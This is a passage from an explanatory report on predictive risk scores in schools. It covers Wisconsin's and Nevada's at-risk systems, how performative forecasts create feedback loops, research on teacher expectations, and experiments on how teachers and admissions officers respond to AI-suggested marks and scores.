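The school-based method also misses struggling students at successful schools. One in ten students in the test fell outside that method's highest-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have more resources and fewer students who need help, so a counsellor is more likely to have time for those who do. That seems fair on average, but a counsellor may still not notice a particular student who is struggling.

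The school-based method leaves less room for teacher bias because it labels no individual student and a single teacher's opinion of a student has almost no influence on the result. Students are still judged by their school, as they were under Ofqual's algorithm, but a strong student loses nothing when her school gets an extra counsellor or smaller classes.

Wisconsin stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described this as a pause while it explored tools that would better meet schools' current needs. The letter did not mention race or the evaluation. The department told schools to use their own data, and the notice was still on its website in August 2026.

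Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) reports a fourth year of growth in the on-time graduation rate, with a record in 2024–25. Students who graduated on time that year were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the state was still producing DEWS scores, so the record doesn't show that schools manage just as well without DEWS.

### When a flag brings money

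Nevada uses its scores to allocate school funding, so a school loses money when an at-risk student isn't flagged. In the 2025 fiscal year, a school received $3,294 for each pupil counted as at risk, on top of a basic $9,414, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report by Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) for the state's school-funding commission.

Nevada's old definition covered every student who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and each student brought in only about $300, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*. Nevada now counts far fewer students, but total funding has more than doubled, to nearly $190 million. At a Las Vegas charter school with many children in poverty, the number of students identified fell sharply, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI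 which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*.

The score flags 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of white students and 4% of Asian students. It flags 24% of boys and 17% of girls. A higher rate brings more money to the schools those students attend. However, schools get no at-risk money for flagged students who also qualify for special education or as English learners, because Nevada pays for only one category per student.

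Tanner and colleagues argue that the score is a better way to target money than poverty is. About 96% of flagged students were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, but so were 82% of all students, and the score identifies those who also have other problems. This argument assumes that the score predicts graduation accurately, which they did not test. They found that 60% of flagged students scored at the lowest level on the state English test, compared with 26% of the others, but this is weak support because the score already uses academic performance. Nevada could check the scores against which students actually graduated, as researchers did in Wisconsin.

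The funding is also unstable. Tanner and colleagues compared the score with direct certification, which identifies students whose families receive certain public assistance.

| Change from 2022–23 to 2023–24 | Risk score | Direct certification |
|---|---|---|
| Students who stopped qualifying because the measure changed | 27% | 12% |
| Students who newly qualified because the measure changed | 30% | 9% |
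| Total at-risk count, Clark County | 0% | −5% |
| Total at-risk count, Washoe County | −36% | −7% |

Some students also moved away, left the public schools or switched to another funding category. Altogether, 47% of the students who counted as at risk in the first year no longer did in the second. Nevada pays schools according to the previous October's count, so a school may receive money for a student who has since recovered or left, but nothing yet for one who has just begun to struggle.

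Educate Nevada Now says the system punishes success, because a student who improves with extra help can cross the cut-off, and her school then loses the money that paid for that help. Nearly 17,000 students lost their status because their scores changed. Some had presumably improved, but others may have crossed the line after a trivial change, and Nevada's figures don't separate the two groups. Brown and Tonking (2026), in *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches*, advised the commission to consider whether students need continued support after they leave the category. They also asked whether such a narrow definition makes large swings unavoidable.

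Even a school that gets the money may not know how to spend it. Some principals told researchers that they didn't know what the 75 factors were, and so might not be recording the right data. The weights are also secret, so principals can't tell whether a student's score is low because of absences, grades or a change of address, which call for different kinds of help. A school-finance researcher quoted by Education Week (2024) thinks the public should be able to understand a funding formula, since it depends on their support.

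Nevada has been considering a change since at least March 2024, when its Commission on School Funding voted to drop the fixed limit of one-fifth of students and let the State Board of Education decide how many qualify. In October 2025, according to Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025), members asked officials to model two alternatives. One would use test results for all students, and the other would select students who are both poor and below the expected standard. In May 2026, Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed removing the limit as one of four possible subjects for the one bill the commission may propose.

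Other states more often use poverty as the measure, as the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) heard that December, but doing so in Nevada would leave less money for each student. Educate Nevada Now estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 students would qualify through direct certification, while the percentages in Tanner and colleagues' report imply about 150,000. If the total stayed at about $200 million, schools would receive between about $1,300 and $2,200 per qualifying student instead of $3,294. Their budgets would be steadier, and they would receive money for poor students who are doing well for now, but they would receive less for each of the students in the most trouble.

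### What has to follow the flag

Whether a teacher's bias helps or hurts a student also depends on what happens when a student is flagged. Great Basin Sun reports that Nevada's system includes a student's grade average among its inputs. An unfairly low grade therefore worsens a student's risk score and makes her school more likely to receive money for her, while a student whose teacher is too generous may miss out. The effect is reversed in university admissions, where generous grades help the student.

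That advantage disappears if the school does nothing for the underrated student. She then has a low grade and a warning based partly on that grade, and a new teacher may take the warning as independent evidence that she is weak. A school can reduce this risk by listing the reasons for a flag, such as 15 missed days or a failed maths course, and by showing the flag only to staff who will act on it.

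A flag is most likely to help when the school has specific support ready, has room for the students it flags, and continues the support long enough for any improvement to last. Without support, even an accurate score only labels the student.

Schools could find out which of these situations they are in by recording what happens after each flag. If they have fewer tutoring places than students near the cut-off, they could assign the places by lottery and compare the students who got one with those who didn't. That would separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of the label, which wasn't possible with the Wisconsin records.

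## How predictions change the results they predict

Social scientists call a forecast self-defeating when people's response to it prevents the predicted result, and self-fulfilling when their response helps bring it about. A school that tutors every student with a high risk score hopes to prevent the poor results the model predicted. If it moves those students to easier classes instead, they may learn less and do as badly as predicted. Students also respond to predictions. A student who hears that she is heading for a C may work harder, or she may give up on applying to a selective university, as English applicants with low predicted grades seem to do.

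If a developer later retrains the model on results that its predictions have changed, this completes a feedback loop. The argument that AI prediction would entrench teacher bias depends on how strong that loop is.

### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, who later led the Wisconsin study, and three colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence what they predict. A forecast that a student will fail maths may affect her result once her teachers have read it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. The theory of performative prediction drops the usual machine learning assumption that next year's students will behave like last year's, whatever the model predicts about them.

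Long before the term was coined, 20th-century social scientists such as Merton and Simon discussed whether anyone could predict social events if people reacted to the predictions. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always achievable, however people react, but that they are often undesirable.

Suppose a school lets a student take advanced maths only if a model predicts that she will pass the exam. If it predicts a pass, she takes the course and passes, but if it predicts a fail, she never learns the material and could not pass. Either prediction would be accurate, so a school that checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that let her take the course. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2026) describes some Dutch pupils in this position,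 who finish in whichever track their teachers recommend.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Most forecasts have a weaker effect than that, and this effect can build up or fade. Suppose, for example, that a group of students would average 60 marks in an exam if their school had an accurate forecast, but the model's forecast is *d* marks too low. Teachers respond by giving them easier work, which lowers their result by *k* × *d* marks, where *k* measures how far the forecast fulfils itself.

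If *d* is 4 and *k* is 0.3, the forecast is 56 and the students lose 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 marks, so they average 58.8 instead of 60. The forecast was 4 marks below what the students could have achieved, but it appears to be off by only 2.8 marks because it lowered their results.

The developer retrains the model on these results and uses it to forecast marks for the next year's students, who are just as able. The new forecast is 58.8, which is 1.2 marks too low, so those students lose 0.36 marks. A year later the forecast is 0.36 marks too low. Retraining on fair results therefore removes the bias within a few rounds, even though each forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

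The outcome is different if the results are biased too. Suppose teachers award the final grades and always mark this group 2 marks too low. In general, if the records are *b* marks too low, the next forecast is too low by

next *d* = *k* × *d* + *b*

and the bias settles at *b*/(1 − *k*), which is 2/0.7, or about 2.9 marks.

| Year | Forecast, fair records | True result | Forecast, biased records | True result | Recorded grade |
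|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Eventually | 60.0 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 57.1 |

When the records are biased, the forecast eventually matches the recorded grade exactly, so an audit of the model's errors would find nothing wrong. A blind exam would reveal the 2 marks that teachers take off, but not the other 0.9 marks, which the students lose because they really have learned less.

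The formula also implies that a bias could sustain itself without biased records only if *k* were at least 1. If *k* were exactly 1, a forecast of 56 would produce a result of 56 every year, and retraining would never change it. If *k* were above 1, the forecasts would get worse each year. If *k* is below 1, the loop adds to the bias, but something else must keep supplying it.

### When help makes the forecast wrong

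Effective help makes *k* negative. Suppose the school responds to the forecast of 56 with tutoring, and each mark of underprediction raises the result by half a mark, so *k* is −0.5. The students then average 62, and the visible error is 6 marks. This forecast looks less accurate than the one that did harm, even though it led to better results.

Careless retraining then makes the model's next forecast 62, which is 2 marks too high for students without extra help. The school gives them less support than usual, and they average 59. The following forecast is 1 mark too low, and the error keeps changing direction each year as it shrinks. If teachers also mark the group 2 marks too low, the bias settles at 2/1.5, or about 1.3 marks. Help therefore offsets part of the teachers' bias, whereas discouragement would add to it.

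*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses American graduation forecasts as an example. Schools want these forecasts to change students' results, but the change complicates training and testing the model. A developer can partly deal with this by recording who received help and predicting how each student would do without it. But if every high-risk student gets a tutor, the records include no similar students who went without one. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a general trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from the results.

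### How strongly teachers' expectations affect results

Most of the evidence on the size of *k* concerns teachers' own expectations. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random and told teachers that these "late bloomers" would soon make dramatic gains in IQ. By the end of the year these pupils had gained more than their classmates, especially in the earlier grades.

Critics found some of the gains hard to believe. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists five "bloomers" with extraordinary changes in IQ, including one from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. Without these five, the difference between the groups disappears. When Rosenthal tried to repeat the experiment at another school, he found no effect. Over the next decade, only about a third of such studies found an effect, though that is more than the one in about twenty expected by chance. Jussim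 concludes that self-fulfilling expectations are real but that any effect on intelligence is probably very small.

Those experiments gave teachers false information, which teachers don't normally rely on. Other researchers measured the expectations teachers formed themselves and compared them with results later in the year, controlling for earlier attainment and motivation. According to Jussim, when expectations were one standard deviation higher, results were typically 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. Expectations predicted test scores mostly because they were accurate, and self-fulfilment accounted for only a quarter to a third of the relationship. In their review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) also found that the effects were usually small and might fade over time.

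If forecasts and results have about the same spread, those figures correspond to a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2. A 2-mark bias in the records would then settle at 2.2 to 2.5 marks in the forecasts. On this evidence, the loop enlarges an existing bias by a tenth to a quarter, so most of the bias in the forecasts comes from the records.

A teacher who expects little from a student may teach her less, or may mark the same work lower. Jussim also separates these two effects, which a model trained on grades would mix together. Expectations predict teachers' grades more strongly than they predict standardised test scores, and the two effects together account for about half of the relationship between expectations and grades. In the invented example, the lost teaching is part of *k* and the harsher marking is part of *b*.

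A more recent study, Hill and Jones's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), suggests an even smaller average effect. It used North Carolina records covering 16,698 teachers of grades 3 to 8. Each year, teachers rated every pupil's mastery of maths and reading on a four-level scale before seeing the pupil's score on the state's multiple-choice test. Because a teacher may have low expectations of a pupil for a good reason, such as a long illness, Hill and Jones worked out how optimistic each teacher usually was from her ratings of pupils in other years. They then compared the same pupil's results under more and less optimistic teachers.

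An expectation one level higher raised a pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. One level is about 1.25 standard deviations on the teachers' scale, so *k* would be roughly 0.06. The gain generally did not last into later years. Hill and Jones found no apparent effect of a future teacher's optimism on a pupil's current score, which would have exposed a flaw in the method. The method can't rule out that optimistic teachers also differ in some other way that helps pupils, in which case even 0.06 would be too high.

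Effects may be larger for outcomes that depend on ambition as well as learning. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) used a national American survey in which two teachers each said how far they expected the same tenth-grader to go in education. It used cases where the teachers disagreed to separate the effect of an expectation from what both teachers knew about the student, and found that higher expectations made students more likely to complete college. Teachers were too optimistic about nearly everyone, as Hill and Jones note in their account of the study, but more so about white students than Black students. Because optimism helps students, a group can therefore lose out without being underrated if teachers are more optimistic about another group. A perfectly accurate model would remove that inequality by taking the extra encouragement away from white students,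 which would be fairer but would not help anyone.

Averages may also understate the effect on the students of most concern here. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects ever found were among African-American students, students from lower social classes and those with a history of low achievement. Effects were also stronger when students had just entered an unfamiliar school. If anything, high expectations seem to help students more than low expectations harm them, contrary to common belief.

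### Biased teachers and later exam results

Expectations are only one way a biased teacher can affect results. Lavy and Megalokonomou (2024), in *The Short- and the Long-Run Impact of Gender-Biased Teachers*, studied more than 400 teachers at 21 Greek high schools. They measured each teacher's bias towards boys or girls by comparing the marks she gave in school exams with the marks from blind-marked national exams that had the same content and format.

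The researchers followed each teacher through about 16 classes and found that those who favoured boys or girls in one class tended to do so in the others. To estimate the effect on a class, they measured the teacher's bias only in her other classes, so a few unusual boys in that class could not distort the result. When a core-subject teacher in 11th grade was one standard deviation more biased towards boys, boys scored 0.09 standard deviations higher in the next year's national exams and girls scored 0.10 lower. Boys were also four percentage points more likely to enter higher education, and girls three points less likely. Girls were four points less likely to choose the teacher's subject at university.

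Biased teachers were also less effective in general, but that alone would not raise boys' results while lowering girls'. The study is good evidence that teacher bias affects students' results in exams that other people mark. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the teachers' marks and how much from unequal attention or encouragement in class. If a school replaced a teacher's predicted grades with a model's, she would still teach the class, and any harm from unequal attention would continue. That harm would lower girls' exam results the next year, and a model trained on those results would predict lower grades for girls without accounting for the cause.

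### When the forecast decides the course

A forecast can have a larger effect when it determines what a student is allowed to study. American colleges often require weaker students to take remedial courses, which earn no credit towards a degree, before college-level ones. Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, followed 12,796 students in a trial at seven community colleges in the State University of New York system. Researchers had randomly assigned the students to one of two placement systems. One used only a standard test, and the other used an algorithm that predicted success in college-level maths and English from test scores, high-school grades and other information.

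The algorithm moved some students up from remedial to college-level courses and others down. Because students were randomly assigned to be placed by either the algorithm or the test, Kopko and Daniels could compare the students it moved with similar students placed by the test.

| Completed a college-level course within nine terms | Algorithm's placement | Test's placement |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up in maths | 48% | 39% |
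| Moved up in English | 55% | 46% |
| Moved down in maths | 40% | 45% |
| Moved down in English | 39% | 45% |

Students were moved down when the algorithm rated them less likely to succeed than the test did. Sending them to remedial courses made them less likely to succeed, so the low forecast was partly self-fulfilling. The gap in completing a college-level course was 15 to 18 percentage points in the first term, when students in remedial courses could not yet have finished one, and later shrank to 5 or 6 points. By then it was significant only at the 10% level, so the lasting harm is less certain than the lasting benefit of moving up. A second trial, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, also found gains of roughly 10 points for students who moved up, according to the American research organisation MDRC.

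Kopko and Daniels argue that access to college-level courses mattered more than accurate placement. They reason that if the algorithm had placed students better, those it moved down should have benefited. But an algorithm can correctly predict that a student will struggle in a course even if remedial teaching would not help her. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, found that the algorithm predicted better than the test. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted to college-level courses passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. Yet the researchers estimated that only 10% of students in maths and 6% in English would benefit from remedial courses. To help students, a college would need to predict who gains from each course, and most students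 would then go straight into the college-level one.

The trial also found that, among students who would do equally well in the college-level course, the test disadvantaged several under-represented groups far more than the algorithm did. The algorithm's inputs included high-school grades, which teachers award, so adding some teacher judgement made placement fairer than using a standardised test alone. However, Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023) report in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* that the new system improved results within groups but had little or no effect on the gaps between them.

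### Results that nobody gets to see

Retraining corrected the model in the invented example because underrated students still sat the exam. But a college that keeps a student out of a course never finds out whether she would have passed. Bergman and colleagues had to build their algorithm from records of students whom earlier rules had let in, then use it to judge students whom those rules had kept out. The trial later admitted some of these students, so the researchers could check the algorithm's predictions for them. The missing results had nearly doubled its error in predicting English performance but made almost no difference in maths.

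If a college retrained such a model each year on its own admissions, a group that the model wrongly rated as weak would rarely enter the course, so the new data would include few of its members and the mistake could persist. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that, in extreme cases, a group can disappear from the training data. The loop can occur even when marking is unbiased and the predictions don't discourage students. A college can break it by regularly admitting some students at random from just below its cut-off and recording how they do.

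### Has anyone measured a complete loop?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured the complete loop in a working school system, in which a model's forecasts change students' results and those results change later forecasts. The New York trial measured the effect of acting on forecasts but did not follow the algorithm through repeated retraining. Wisconsin's evaluation could not establish whether the state's risk labels affected graduation.

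*Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention* (2025) describes a prototype that collects feedback on the help students receive and retrains to update its forecasts. After retraining, the forecast scores of five students rose by between 1.6 and 5.8 points. This is evidence that the software responded to better attendance and more tutoring in its inputs, but not that the students' actual scores rose.

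Hasan and Khan (2023), in *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*, tested the effect of showing students an AI forecast of their final grade. They randomly divided 65 first-year students on a computing course in Nebraska into two groups. One group received three messages during the term with a forecast, from "good" to "at-risk". The other group's messages said that the AI could not make a prediction. Three of the 32 students who received forecasts failed, compared with nine of the 33 in the other group.

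This looks like a self-defeating forecast, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tested only for an improvement, and the result would probably not have been statistically significant if they had also tested for harm. The message that the AI could not make a prediction may itself have worried students. Of the 24 students in the forecast group who answered a survey, ten said they had never used the forecasting app.

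Larger trials would give a more reliable answer. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the forecasts at random and checking whether the results differ. Their formula for the smallest useful number of students in each group is

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*g*²)

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' pass rates and *g* is the difference between them. If forecasts changed the pass rate from 80% to 85%, *N* would be about 440. For a change from 80% to 81% it would be about 12,000. Even then the trial would detect the effect only about half the time, so researchers would want roughly twice as many.

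The method also assumes that forecasts affect all students in the same way. If a low forecast spurs on confident students and discourages anxious ones, the effects may cancel out on average, and the test would miss both. Few schools would agree to tell teachers that randomly chosen children are likely to fail, but randomising whether teachers see a genuine forecast would be easier to defend.

### One teacher's bias and one model's

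A teacher's bias affects a limited number of students, and a student usually escapes it when she changes teachers. At 25 students per class, a Greek teacher in Lavy and Megalokonomou's study would have taught about 400 students in 16 classes. In North Carolina, Hill and Jones found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how optimistic a pupil's teacher was one year and how optimistic her teacher was the next. About 69% of pupils had at least one teacher who was more optimistic than average and at least one who was less optimistic.

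Suppose ten teachers each forecast a student's results at some point during her time at school, and each is typically wrong by 4 marks, independently of the others. Their errors will partly cancel, so the average error will typically be about 1.3 marks. If one model makes all ten forecasts from much the same records, it may be 4 marks too low every time. A model used across Wisconsin could make the same mistake about similar students in every school.

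Repeating the same forecast may also make its effect last. Gains from high expectations usually fade, but Hill and Jones found that when a pupil had the same teacher for two years, the teacher's first-year optimism had an even larger effect on scores in the second year. A model could have a similar effect by giving the same low forecast to each new teacher, who might otherwise have judged the pupil afresh. Nobody has tested this, and a model's forecast may influence a teacher much less than her own opinion does.

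The difference in scale is smaller for biases that most teachers share. If teachers across England tend to predict higher grades for girls than for boys with the same results, a boy who changes teacher will still tend to get lower predictions. A state can also correct one model far more quickly than it can change the habits of thousands of teachers, provided it has fair results to check the model against. And a model doesn't have to cover a whole state. Bergman and colleagues built a separate algorithm for each college and subject, so a mistake in one would affect only that subject at that college, but each algorithm had fewer students to learn from.

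## What teachers do with a model's judgement

A teacher with the final say over a model's predicted grades makes the result fairer only if she follows the model where it is more accurate than she is and overrides it where it is not. Most proposals for AI prediction give a teacher the final say on the assumption that she will catch the model's mistakes, and laws that require human oversight rest on the same assumption.

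### Three ways to misuse a forecast

Over-reliance means accepting a forecast the teacher had good reason to reject. Undue distrust means rejecting or discounting a forecast that is better than her own. Selective following means accepting forecasts that fit a stereotype and overriding those that do not.

In an invented example, every student in groups A and B will get 60 marks in an exam. Their teacher expects 60 from everyone in group A but only 57 from everyone in group B. A fair model forecasts 64 for half the students in each group and 56 for the other half, so its average forecast is right for both groups. A biased model makes the same errors but also takes five marks off every forecast for group B. The table shows the gap between the groups' average forecasts once the teacher has made her decisions.

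| What the teacher does | Gap with the fair model | Gap with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 3 | 3 |
| Moves halfway towards the model | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always accepts the model's forecast | 0 | 5 |
| Accepts only higher forecasts for group A and only lower ones for group B | 5.5 | 8 |

If the teacher distrusts the fair model, her own bias doesn't change. If she relies on the biased one, the gap grows from 3 marks to 5. Selective following widens the gap most, to 5.5 marks, even with a fair model. In group A, she accepts the 64s and keeps her own 60 for the rest, for an average of 62. In group B, she accepts the 56s and keeps her own 57 for the rest, for an average of 56.5.

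To detect the teacher's bias, the school would have to check whether her changes raise one group's forecasts and lower the other's. Auditing the model would not reveal the bias, because the model is fair. Counting her overrides would not reveal it either, since she accepts half of the forecasts in each group.

### Harsh marks with an AI label

The most direct test of whether teachers catch a machine's mistakes is a study of marking, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). In it, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's answers in the subject they taught, already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the five parts were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous.

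The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave her own mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair mark, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap.

| Mark attached to the work | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
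|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger than it was for a colleague (an adjusted difference of 0.30 on a gap of 1.38). The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. The rest comes from adjusting for factors such as teachers' subject, county, age and usual leniency, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

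For generous marks, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels. This is weak evidence that the label made no difference, because the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

Seeing a suggested mark may have mattered more than who had supposedly given it. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks out. Teachers who thought the mark was a colleague's were still 1.4 marks out on average, even though a checklist made the right mark easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues think teachers anchored on the 5, meaning they started from it and did not move far enough. However, no teachers marked this work without a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot distinguish anchoring from disagreement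 with the checklist.

The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The researchers warn that the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Still, the results give schools little reason to assume that the teachers keenest to use AI will check its judgements most carefully.

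The reason the label mattered is less clear. In one analysis, the researchers attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI marker as more able than a harsh colleague, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and generous marks. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Surveys of teachers' trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

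The experiment did not vary the student's identity, so it does not show whether teachers check AI marks less carefully for some groups. But if an AI marker was too harsh towards only one group, by three marks, teachers' corrections would still leave a gap of about 1.7 marks on these figures, compared with 1.4 if a colleague had made the same mistake.

A teacher checking a forecast has a harder task, because she has no checklist and the result does not exist yet. She might therefore rely more on the model, or more on her own opinion of the student. An explanation from the model could help her judge. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered trial with about 1,500 teachers, designed to test whether a short rationale helps them accept correct AI marks and reject wrong ones. Its registry entry gives no results.

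### What college advisers know that a model does not

A teacher has good reason to override a model when they know something relevant that is not in the data. Georgia State University tested an advising programme on 1,037 students who started in 2016. It randomly assigned about half to specially trained advisers, who used an early-warning system, reviewed students' degree plans and offered help promptly. The rest had ordinary advisers.

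After four years, students in the programme had earned six more credits on average and had a grade average 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, and only Georgia State found significant benefits.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied what the programme's five advisers did in 5,269 meetings. The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as telling a student to correct her timetable or see her instructor. The researchers compared students who would look alike to an algorithm, and checked whether the help they got was related to how they did later. If it was, the advisers had probably used information that the algorithm lacked.

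Five kinds of help met this condition. On that basis, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used such information to target two-thirds of their interventions. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which university records often miss.

"Plausibly" is an important qualification, because advisers who recognised struggling students but gave them useless advice would also meet the condition. The researchers also tested so many kinds of help that one or two could meet it by chance. They didn't have the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they could not tell whether an adviser had followed a score or overridden it. The trial compared a whole programme with ordinary advising, so it does not show that the scores contributed to the programme's success.

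The same personal knowledge can also cause bias. Learning that a student has trouble at home might lead an adviser to find her a grant, or lead a teacher to expect less of her, as some Dutch teachers in Geven's survey seemed to do. It is safer to use such knowledge to decide what help a student needs than to lower her forecast.

### Admissions officers who hardly reacted

In another field experiment, experts barely responded to the score they saw. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle.

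Each applicant had scores from two models, and the researchers randomly chose which one the admissions officers would see. This let the researchers test the effect of showing the more favourable score without giving anyone a score they knew to be worse.

Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart, and the researchers found no clear effect among ethnic minority applicants or those who were the first in their family to go to college.

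A modest influence is still possible. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. At the upper end, a lucky score would raise an applicant's chance from about 4% to 5%, which matters a good deal to applicants to a university this selective.

The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score only as a rough guide to which applications deserved early or extra attention. The score also predicted what their own office would normally decide, so it may have given them little new information. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment cannot show what would have changed if the officers had seen no scores.

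Lee and colleagues see the result as a sign that expert judgement can limit the effect of arbitrary differences between models. That protects applicants from a bad model, but officers who pay little attention to a score will also miss its corrections to their own judgement. If the officers had been underrating a group of applicants, a fairer model would probably have changed few decisions.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own information. A teacher could easily do the same with a model that works from grades she awarded, even though its agreement with her would partly reflect her own opinion.

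### Overrides that favour one group

The evidence on how people selectively follow a model's advice comes mainly from courts and child welfare. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

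In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, the staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate narrowed a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children in the share of cases investigated. Staff who combined it with their own judgement reduced the gap to 9 points. A related study of child-welfare calls found that staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the score was wrong. Human discretion can therefore widen a gap or narrow it, and neither case shows what teachers would do.

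*Teacher Biases and AI*, a trial registered with the AEA RCT Registry in January 2026, should provide more direct evidence. The researchers planned to have 3,000 teachers mark handwritten student work, with different names attached to identical scripts. A third would work alone, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would have an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers could then compare the gaps in marks between names across these conditions to see whether AI help shrinks the teachers' bias or adds to it.

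The trial was due to end in July 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. In August, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* still listed the question among the team's future projects. The trial is also about marking, where the teacher can see the work, so it would not settle how teachers treat forecasts about students they know.

### A test score that can only raise a recommendation

The best evidence that outside information can reduce teachers' bias comes from Dutch track recommendations. Ichino and colleagues studied pupils who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016. Each teacher first made a provisional recommendation, and the pupil then took a computer-marked national test. If the score pointed to a higher track, the teacher had to reconsider and could raise the recommendation, but a low score could not reduce it.

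As in the Wisconsin evaluation, the researchers compared pupils on either side of a cutoff, in this case the score needed for reconsideration. For example, pupils provisionally recommended for HAVO, the lower of the two academic tracks, needed 540 points, so the researchers compared those who scored 540 with those who scored 539. Across all tracks and both years, about 27,700 pupils were at a cutoff or one point below it.

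To judge whether the changes were good ones, Ichino and colleagues divided pupils into three groups.

- "Helpable" pupils finish a higher track if their teacher recommends it, but not otherwise.
- "Always high" pupils finish the higher track whatever the teacher recommends.
- "Always low" pupils do not finish it even with a recommendation.

Raising the recommendation is the right choice for helpable pupils, because it can change how far they get, and for always-high pupils, because it saves them from having to switch tracks later. An always-low pupil whose recommendation is raised may have to switch down.

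Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child under both recommendations, so the researchers could not sort individual pupils into these groups. They could, however, set limits on the size of each group. Reaching the cutoff raised the share of pupils who finished a higher track by 4.4 percentage points, and helpable pupils made up at most 68% of the total. The share of helpable pupils whose recommendation rose because of the rule was therefore at least

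4.4 / 68 = 6.5%

If fewer pupils could be helped, the percentage would be higher. The table shows the results for all three groups, with the middle column calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Group | Extra raised recommendations per 1,000 pupils at the cutoff | Share of the group affected |
|---|---|---|
| Helpable | 44 | at least 6% |
| Always high | 15 | about 6% |
| Always low | 51 | at least 7% |

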